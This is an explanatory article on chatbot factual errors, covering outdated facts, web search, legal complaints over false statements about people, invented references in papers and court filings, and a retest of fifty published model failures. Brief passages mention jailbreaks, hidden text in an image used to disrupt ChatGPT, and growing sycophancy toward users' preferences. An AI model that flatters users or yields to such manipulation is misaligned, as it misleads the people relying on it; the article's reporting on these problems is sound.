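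The outdated asylum allowance is harder to explain by the knowledge cutoff alone. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment as £8.86, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the test began. Gemini and Claude stated the old figure outright in some answers. The training text of some of these models may already have included the new rate, but on fewer pages than the old one. Search results can have the same imbalance, because pages from 2024 stay online after the rate changes. To give the current rate, the chatbot has to rely on the newer page or, better still, the government's own.

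### Wrong on one day and right on another

Full Fact also asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they answered 2022, when the team won its previous European title. A chatbot whose training text ended before the 2025 final could alternate like this if it searched only on some days. Random choice of tokens, different search results or a change to the product could have the same effect.

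This variation makes it hard to tell whether an error has been corrected. Suppose a chatbot gives the old answer on 5% of days, at random. A user who checks once has a 95% chance of seeing the right answer and may conclude there is no problem. Someone who checks on 70 days has about a 3% chance of never seeing the error (0.95⁷⁰). Daily repetition is therefore the most valuable part of Full Fact's design, and a developer that claims to have corrected a model's answer about a changing fact should test the correction in much the same way.

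The test also has to use the product that people use. For the preprint on ChatGPT's searches, the researchers put the same questions to Google and to OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models. Search Engine Journal reports that the two together found only 26.2% of the pages that ChatGPT cited when it ran on GPT-5.5 Instant. A correct answer from the API may therefore rest on different pages from the answer in the app.

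### Follow-up questions in law, medicine and coding

Most of Full Fact's questions have short, published answers. *HalluHard* (2026) tests harder work, using 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Each conversation starts with a prepared question and continues with follow-ups, so one false answer can lead to another. If a chatbot gets Ellingvik's birth year wrong and the user then asks how old she was at her first concert, the chatbot may calculate her age from the wrong year without searching again.

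*HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if the source behind it is wrong or if the source is real but doesn't support it. This is stricter than checking whether the claim is false, since a true claim with the wrong source also fails.

In the results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search removed up to half of the failures, but the remaining rate is far too high for anyone who wants to rely on legal or medical claims without checking them. The researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use, and newer models may do better. The rate also depended on the model's size and ability, how much it reasoned and how far the conversation had gone, so it can vary a lot even with search.

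### What search repairs and what it adds

Search can correct an outdated fact without anyone at the company knowing about the error. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, and often cited the Full Fact articles that had in effect corrected them. Others kept repeating the error.

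The same dependence on published pages means that search tools can repeat a false claim until a correction is published. In autumn 2026 a video that was probably altered with AI accused a Texas candidate for the United States Senate of sexual misconduct. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated the false accusation, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce when NewsGuard first asked. That explanation is fair, but a chatbot could also have said that nobody had confirmed the accusation.

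Chatbots reject older falsehoods more reliably than new ones. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected widespread conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users insisted on them. This fits Full Fact's finding that none of the five chatbots it tested repeated the core misinformation on sensitive subjects. Well-known falsehoods have been rebutted for years, and those rebuttals appear in both the training text and the search results. A new falsehood has no rebuttals in either place, and a model could not repeat it without search, so search adds a kind of error that the model would not otherwise make.

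Search also reduces invention, as *HalluHard* suggests, because a model that has a relevant page is less likely to fill a gap with made-up details. It helps much less when no page covers the detail, as with Ellingvik's birthday before the newspaper printed it. It also gives the model more text to misread. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of eight chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections. In one answer, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November, as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The deadline was a week earlier. A page about the election would normally contain both dates, so the model may have picked the wrong one from a correct source.

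Search doesn't prevent reasoning errors either, and it can give the model new numbers to reason badly with, as it did with the small-boats figure. Gemini's subtraction was correct, but its answer included 1 August, and using a calculator or a short program for the subtraction wouldn't have changed that.

Search has to correct an outdated fact again in every conversation, because the old prime minister's name or the old allowance is still in the model's weights. The chatbot can give the old answer whenever it skips the search or finds an outdated page. Training a new version on later text can correct the weights, until the facts change again.

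## False statements about named people: correction demanded by law

A person whom a chatbot describes falsely may be able to demand a correction, whereas most people who notice an error can only report it. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected, and in many countries a person or company can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation. Such demands usually concern one error, but developers have no reliable way to correct a single fact in a model's weights.

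### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires an organization that processes personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Article 16 gives individuals a right to rectification, so someone whose bank has the wrong birth year on file can make the bank change it. Article 15 gives them a right to see their data and find out its source.

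A clerk can correct a birth year in a bank's database by overwriting one field, but a language model has no such field and may give the wrong year in only some of its answers. The developer could try to correct the answers, the weights or the training text, and the regulation, which predates chatbots, doesn't specify which. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On that test, a comic story in which a real mayor robs a bank would probably fall outside the regulation, while a biography with an invented conviction would fall within it.

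### A wrong birthday

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him instead of replying that it didn't have the information. This is the same kind of error as the invented birthday of the organist Marta Ellingvik.

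Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it processed about Schrems, where they came from or who received them.

OpenAI's reported answer leaves out the option of having ChatGPT say that it didn't know the date. That would have stopped the false date from appearing without OpenAI having to find the true one. But training a model to abstain changes its answers about many people at once, so it is a slow way to satisfy one complainant.

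Narrower blocking may also have become more practical since then. In May 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws. OpenAI then agreed to test measures that make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. If these measures work, a model can withhold those details and still discuss the public figure.

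### An invented murder

The second complaint concerns a far more harmful error. According to Silicon UK, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never held public office or attracted public attention, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It added that the two boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen was serving 21 years in prison.

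None of this had happened. But noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority, points out that ChatGPT had Holmen's home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between them nearly right. These details made the story more believable to anyone who knew him. They could have come from the training text or from lucky guesses. Silicon UK reports that Holmen typed the question among other prompts, which may also have influenced the answer if they were in the same conversation.

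When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received what noyb calls a "template-answer". noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb acknowledged this version no longer called Holmen a murderer. The improvement came from a general update, and noyb does not mention any fix that OpenAI made specifically for him. The complaint says only that search might make the false answer less likely, and notes that the original conversation still existed.

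noyb also argued that the false information remained in OpenAI's system, which is hard to establish. The model may never have stored the murder story as a fact, and could have invented a different life for Holmen on the next run. Still, search doesn't change the weights that made the story likely, so noyb had good reason to doubt that the problem had gone.

The complaint has probably helped Holmen more than anything else. A search for his name now finds news reports that ChatGPT falsely accused him, and later models can learn this from their training text. The reports also put his name next to the word "murder" many times, which a model could misread. Someone whose case never reached the news has no such reports to help correct the error.

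### Two complaints in Dublin

Neither complaint has led to a decision. Under the GDPR, one national authority normally leads a cross-border case. For OpenAI, which has its European base in Dublin, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Austria's authority first tried to bring about a settlement. In June 2024, OpenAI sent Schrems another reply about his data, but it still seemed incomplete to noyb. The case reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

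noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint away from the Irish regulator by directing it at OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office, where it had found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales work. The Irish commission had nevertheless taken the lead by June 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the birthday complaint as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it, and noyb listed Holmen's as pending in late November.

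The Irish commission can also close a complaint without deciding what the law requires. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes another case, in which someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passing mention of a person. Its search for this person's verified data found nothing. It promised to filter that data out of future training. When the complainant did not respond to a final inquiry, the commission treated the complaint as withdrawn.

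Filtering training data might not help Holmen. It would affect only later models, and because the model invented the murders, there may be no false text to remove. If the filter removed all text about him, a later model might not recognize his name and so be more likely to decline to answer. But if a few mentions got past the filter, the model might recognize his name and have even less information to answer from.

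### Blocking a name

OpenAI had used blocking before Schrems's complaint. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik had asked the company what data it held about him and how it had obtained them. He wrote that OpenAI tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him. He called this "an obvious misunderstanding", since he still didn't know what data the company held.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that other names did the same, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery in a case where he was the whistleblower. It had also falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT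 could soon write it again.

The abrupt stop suggests an output filter, since a model trained to decline a question would normally write a polite refusal. The names also still worked in OpenAI's API. The filter kept ChatGPT from writing that Brian Hood went to prison, but it did not change the model's weights. The same model could still repeat the false claim in other companies' products, or in ChatGPT if it called him "the mayor" instead of naming him.

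Such a filter also blocks true statements, including that Hood helped expose the bribery, and affects everyone with the same name. A teacher with a Brian Hood in the class could not get ChatGPT to write out the class list. People could also use the filter to disrupt ChatGPT deliberately. One tester hid "David Mayer" in faint print in an image, and ChatGPT broke off when it read the image. A website owner could presumably have hidden a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarizing it.

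Someone falsely accused of murder may still benefit from a filter that blocks all answers about them. A filter takes effect quickly, works however the user words the question, and is easy for that person to check. Blocking all answers about Holmen would have deprived the public of very little, but Schrems is a prominent campaigner, so blocking all answers about him would have withheld much more. This supports OpenAI's reluctance to do so over a wrong birthday.

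### Whether difficulty is an excuse

OpenAI has described factual accuracy in language models as "an area of active research". In its terms, quoted in noyb's second complaint, it warns that because machine learning is probabilistic, output may not accurately reflect real people. A developer's best legal argument is that the GDPR requires only reasonable steps. ChatGPT answers open questions about millions of people, and OpenAI has no record of the true facts about most of them. OpenAI could not guarantee that every answer is true, and blocking answers about everyone who complains would remove a lot of accurate information.

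noyb's position is that a company should not use a system to generate information about people if the system cannot do so accurately. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that technology has to follow the law, "not the other way around". Another of its lawyers, Joakim Söderberg, rejected the small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, saying that a company can't spread false information and then add that it may all be untrue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*. A warning also does nothing for the person described, who may never see the conversation.

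The EDPB (2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, supports noyb on one point. Its ChatGPT task force reported that developers cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR, particularly since they must consider data protection when designing a system. But these views were preliminary, as Cross-Border Data Forum notes, and they don't settle what counts as a reasonable step.

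Regulators have also asked for complaint procedures. Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the restriction on condition that OpenAI set up a way for people to have their data corrected or erased, according to Chiara (2025). Canadian regulators, who began investigating the same year, still criticized the lack of any way to access, correct or delete personal data. OpenAI promised them a better explanation of how users can challenge ChatGPT's accuracy. A better explanation would help people report errors, but it wouldn't give OpenAI new ways to correct them.

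noyb is right that a company can't excuse a false accusation by pointing to a design it chose. Its demand for fine-tuning is less convincing. An answer of "I don't know" would also be accurate, and it would be easier to check than a change to the weights.

### What courts make of warnings

A court in the US state of Georgia gave considerable weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. Two years earlier, Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary was accurate when he pasted in parts of the text. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit did not mention Walters.

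Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost before trial, for several independent reasons. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had said it couldn't read the link and OpenAI warned users about errors. The court also found no evidence of negligence. It counted the warnings as part of OpenAI's care, and held that a company is not negligent merely because it releases a product that can make mistakes. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he could not. He had not suffered any actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

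German courts have been stricter with Google's AI Overviews. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg banned an overview containing invented harsh customer criticism of a company, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). Google had ignored the company's request to remove the claim and could not produce sound sources for it in court. The court held that Google must react once someone specifically shows that a statement is false, but did not make it liable for every error.

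A court in Munich went further in May 2026, after two related publishing companies objected to overviews that appeared for searches including the word "scam" (TCI Rechtsanwälte, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). The order, in a translation published by PPC Land (2026), bans claims that one of the companies lures customers into subscription traps, demands money they have already paid and ignores written inquiries. Dernbach's *Wegweisendes Urteil in München* reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that did not appear in the linked sources.

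LG München I (2026) treats Google's AI overviews as Google's own content and denies them the legal protection that search engines have for ordinary results. The court rejected Google's arguments that it had not adopted other people's content as its own, that users could check the links, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. It reasoned that an overview makes a complete statement in its own words and gives the reader no sign that it is unreliable. Even the label "created with AI" didn't change this, according to Dr. Web's *Haftet Google bald für seine KI-Antworten?*. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, PPC Land reports.

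The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted damages for a statement that one sceptical reader had seen and disbelieved. The publishers wanted a court order to stop Google from showing false claims to the public, and German law doesn't require proof of negligence for such an order. A warning can therefore protect a developer from paying damages for a past error without entitling it to repeat the error.

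The Munich ruling was a preliminary injunction and not yet final in June 2026. The court rejected part of the publishers' request and ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. But the order covers particular claims about particular companies, and Google could comply by showing no overview when someone searches for them. It would not have to fix whatever caused the system to confuse one company with another, so the system could make the same error about a third publisher.

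Google responded that it invests heavily to ensure that the vast majority of overviews are correct. Dr. Web reports that an analysis by the startup Oumi for the *New York Times* found 91% of overviews to be correct. Even a much higher average accuracy would do little to help the publishers, because a system that confuses two companies may repeat the same false claim to most people who search for one of them.

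## Invented references in science and in court

Invented references are citations of articles, books or court decisions that don't exist. They are a whole class of error, unlike the few false claims about particular people or companies in the Georgia and Munich rulings. They are unusually easy to count because anyone can look up the cited work, and researchers have counted them since ChatGPT's first months. The best recent models invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the number of invented references in scientific papers and court filings has grown.

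### Literature reviews on 42 topics

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). These were typical subjects for first-year American students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and a bibliography of at least five scholarly works. All 84 reviews were much shorter than that, but together they cited 636 works.

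The researchers searched for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed, the library catalogue WorldCat and other sources. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both the title and the authors, so they classed a citation of a real article with the wrong journal name as an error but not a fabrication. When they found no match, they also browsed the journal issue that the model had named.

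| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

Nearly all the fabricated article citations named a real journal, which made them look legitimate. Wrong dates, volume numbers and page numbers were the most common errors in references to real works. Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references, and 62% of GPT-4's, were both real and free of substantive errors.

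The share of references that were fabricated was about two thirds lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of fabricated references fell by only 39%, from 121 to 74.

### The same prompts in 2026

Queen and Zou of Stanford sent the same prompts to newer models for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), a retest of 50 published findings. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some other models still did.

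They classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that by September 2026 the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, according to a trend fitted to 20 models released since July 2024. If the effect is simply the share of fabricated references, a fifth of 55% is 11%, not very far below GPT-4's 18%. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. The label is therefore weaker evidence than the result for the two named models. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out.

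More specialized requests produced more fabrications, at least in models from 2025. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders questioned ChatGPT about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and got 2,736 references. About 7% were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail, including the article's PubMed ID number. Only 8% of the answers had no reference errors. Stonehenge and Brexit are easier subjects because a model needs to cite only a handful of well-known works.

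### Why newer models invent fewer references

Better recall probably explains much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since ChatGPT normally answered from its weights alone in April 2023. Kalai and colleagues suggested that neural networks store titles unreliably, and a more capable model may store more of them reliably. The results for book chapters fit this explanation, because chapter titles probably appear in fewer places than article titles. Model size also mattered in *HalluHard*, the test of difficult conversations. The hallucination rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano and 72% for the full GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

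Search alone cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors by about four fifths on *HalluHard*'s research questions. A model that has just found an article can copy its title instead of reconstructing it. But search can explain the results of Queen and Zou only if the models they tested could use it.

Training models to abstain is a less convincing explanation for the early improvement, because GPT-4 cited more works than GPT-3.5. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training on human feedback can encourage confident guesses, and a request for at least five sources encourages them further. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one, so all the fabrications came from requests for references. A newer model could still have learned to cite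 works only when its confidence is high, which would shorten its bibliographies.

Developers may also have trained their models specifically to avoid this failure. It has been notorious since 2023, and it suits reinforcement learning because a program can look up each title and reward the model for real ones. In the audit, improvement differed by provider, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as general progress. The 42 topics have also been public since 2023, so later models may have seen them in training.

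The published results don't separate these causes. Researchers would have to run the same models with and without search, on new topics as well as the old ones, to tell them apart. The cause affects how long the correction will last, because an improvement that depends on search disappears whenever the model doesn't search, while better recall should carry over to other subjects.

### Counting invented references in papers

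In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

The researchers first searched two large databases for the titles and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and repaired badly extracted titles. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that were still unmatched.

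Even then, an unmatched title may belong to a real but obscure work, so the researchers didn't try to identify individual fabricated references. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable through late 2022, before language models came into wide use. The researchers treated that share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it.

| Archive | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
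|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued after August. They consider this a lower bound because they matched references leniently and only by title.

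Several results suggest that language models caused the excess, though it could have other causes. Papers with more linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of fabricated references, as did research fields where such writing was more common. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references had no match, as would be expected if authors took a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them.

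A second audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, found the same rise but far fewer fabrications. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and identified 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, the later figure is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive.

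The estimates differ partly because Topaz's team flagged individual references while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. The choice of references may matter more. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes that Topaz's team tried to verify "references with PMIDs", the numbers PubMed uses to identify articles. If the team checked only references that already had a PMID, it would have missed many fabricated ones, because a work that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own. The scale of the problem in medicine is therefore uncertain by a factor of about twenty, though both audits date the sharp increase to mid-2024.

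A third estimate counts affected papers rather than references. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand, according to Infobae's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían incluir citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial* (2026). At least 65, or about 1.6% of those screened, cited a work that doesn't exist. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million papers published that year would contain such a reference. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so by hand.

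### Counting cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the first known court cases of this kind, lawyers suing an airline in New York cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal decisions in cases where AI produced false material, typically invented citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the two totals for 2025 in the table below. The May total is from Charlotin's list, and the October total is from a blog post by the vendor Vaquill (2026), which places 1,492 of the cases in the United States.

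| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 18 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

A running total can only rise, so the rate of new cases is more informative. That rate rose sharply in the winter of 2025–26 and then held steady at about five a day, which is still high. The figures depend on when Charlotin found each decision, and one decision may involve many false citations.

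Courts may be finding more of these errors because judges and opposing lawyers now look for them. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak. The list depends on a court noticing the problem, and few people reread filings in closed cases, so better detection would mostly add new cases. The audits of scientific papers are stronger evidence of a real increase, because they applied the same checks to older and newer papers.

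### How the rate can fall while the count rises

The number of false references can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Suppose people ask chatbots for 10,000 references a month and half of the works don't exist, which makes 5,000 false references. If a few years later only 5% don't exist, but people ask for 200,000 references a month, the number of false references doubles to 10,000.

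The number that reaches print also depends on checking:

false references in print = references supplied × share that don't exist × share of those that nobody catches

If people caught 80% of the false references in the first month and 60% in the later one, the number in print would rise from 1,000 to 4,000. People may well check less as models improve, because someone who has found twenty good references in a row is probably less likely to look up the next one than someone who has found that half of a chatbot's references don't exist.

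Topaz became interested in fabricated references after an AI app he was using to polish a paper added one, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. The fake reference got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still in the published versions. arXiv moderators reject a disproportionate number of papers with fabricated references, but an estimated 78.8% of those references still get through.

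Automated checks can help, but asking a language model whether a reference is real works badly for new papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested such checkers and found that Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 79% from 2024 and 2025. A database search avoids this problem, but it can become less reliable as fabricated references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. An author who looks up the title may take the entry as confirmation, and a later model may learn the reference from its training text.

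The count is also high because many people don't use the best model. In August 2023, GPT-3.5 was free and GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so people who didn't pay got fabrications at about three times the rate. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that most of the American cases on Charlotin's list involved people representing themselves, who she notes depend on free or low-cost tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson show in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that filings with invented citations are increasing steadily among both lawyers and people representing themselves.

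The dates also explain some of the apparent contradiction. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and Topaz's end in February 2026. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so any models used to write the papers in either audit dated from 2025 or earlier. Neither audit can show how GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 has affected the number of invented references.

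### Real references that don't support the claim

Suppose a chatbot gives the invented birthday of the organist Marta Ellingvik and cites a real history of Norwegian church music that never mentions her. A title search finds the book, and the reference passes every check described so far. Somebody has to read the book to discover the error. Zhao and colleagues consider such misused references more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

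Search reduces these errors less than it reduces invented references, as *HalluHard*'s separate scores for the two show.

| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Reference errors | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Content the source doesn't support | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Both rates fell with search, so it did not simply replace one kind of error with the other. But the ratio of unsupported content to reference errors rose from about two to one without search to about four to one with it. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones that a database can't catch.

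Models can also give a correct answer but cite the wrong evidence. In the CiteVQA benchmark, models answer questions about long documents and must mark the passage, table or figure that supports each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone but 59 when the evidence also had to be right, according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*.

McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested three AI tools on the whole task of reviewing a subject, using 102 articles connected with a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools received all the articles, so they had no need to invent any. They correctly identified the 18 that discussed the pattern at length, but wrongly included in that group between 40% and 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which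 review, judged the reviews largely accurate but found unsupported claims, faulty quotations and exaggerated statements of consensus.

Legal research tools have the same weakness even when they retrieve real decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Charlotin records misrepresented decisions separately from fabricated ones. In a British immigration case from November 2025, he lists one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones, and looking up the citations would have exposed only the fabricated one.

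## Fifty published failures tested again on newer models

The drop in invented references on Walters and Wilder's 42 topics is one of fifty results that Queen and Zou published on 2 November 2026. They wanted to know how long published findings about language models stay true. Much of what people believe about chatbots, such as that they can't count the letters in a word, comes from tests of models that few people still use.

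According to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*, the fifty findings are widely cited model traits reported in papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. Only some concern factual errors. Others concern social bias, flattery, leaks of private details or "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. The researchers repeated each test with the original prompts on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size, and only some had open weights.

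Famous failures are worth retesting because people keep citing them, but they aren't typical. A result often becomes famous because it was unusually striking, and developers are more likely to have heard of it, so failures that nobody cites may well last longer.

### How much of a failure is left

For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated a relative effect size, e:

e = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper

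A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as when the paper appeared, and 0 means it has disappeared. The researchers fitted a trend line to the effects in the 20 models by release date and took its value for 30 September 2026. If a fifth or less of the original effect remained, they called the finding "expired". Otherwise they called it weakened, persistent or strengthened.

A finding counts as expired when the failure rate falls to a fifth of the original rate or less, so an expired failure can still be more common than a weakened one. A finding whose failure rate drops from 80% to 16% has expired, even though models still fail about one time in six. A finding whose rate drops from 10% to 3% has only weakened.

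The trend also hides differences between models. If 18 models have an effect of 0.1 and two models near the middle of the period have an effect of 0.9, the average is 0.18 and the finding counts as expired. A user of one of those two models would see almost no improvement.

When a straight line is fitted to 20 models spaced evenly in time, the estimate for the last date is also about twice as uncertain as the estimate for the middle of the period, so a finding close to the one-fifth threshold could easily have received the other label. If more of the recent models were large, some of the apparent progress over time would be due to their size.

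### What faded and what grew

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, giving up right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, inventing package names, hallucinating in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

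Most of the findings that no longer hold for newer models are failures of ability. They include errors in arithmetic in bases other than ten, and a tendency to miss a fact in the middle of a long document that the model would have found near the beginning or end. The second failure matters for search, because the pages a chatbot retrieves can make the prompt very long.

Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception and eleven of the other thirty. Groups this small can differ a lot by chance.

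Queen and Zou report that most of the fifty effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. Those that expired took about 16 months on average to do so, according to UA.News. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about a month and a half after a paper described the problem, but their tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

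The 16-month average underestimates how long a typical finding lasts because it leaves out the 28 that had not expired. An average human lifespan calculated only from people who have already died has the same fault. Findings from late 2025 had less than a year to expire, so any that expired did so quickly. The expiry dates of early findings are also uncertain. If a failure from 2023 had disappeared by early 2024, even the oldest models in the panel would be free of it, so testing them could not show when it disappeared.

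### Why letters are hard to count

Губайловский writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that one of the repeated prompts was the question of how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Models used to get this wrong but now almost always give the right answer, three.

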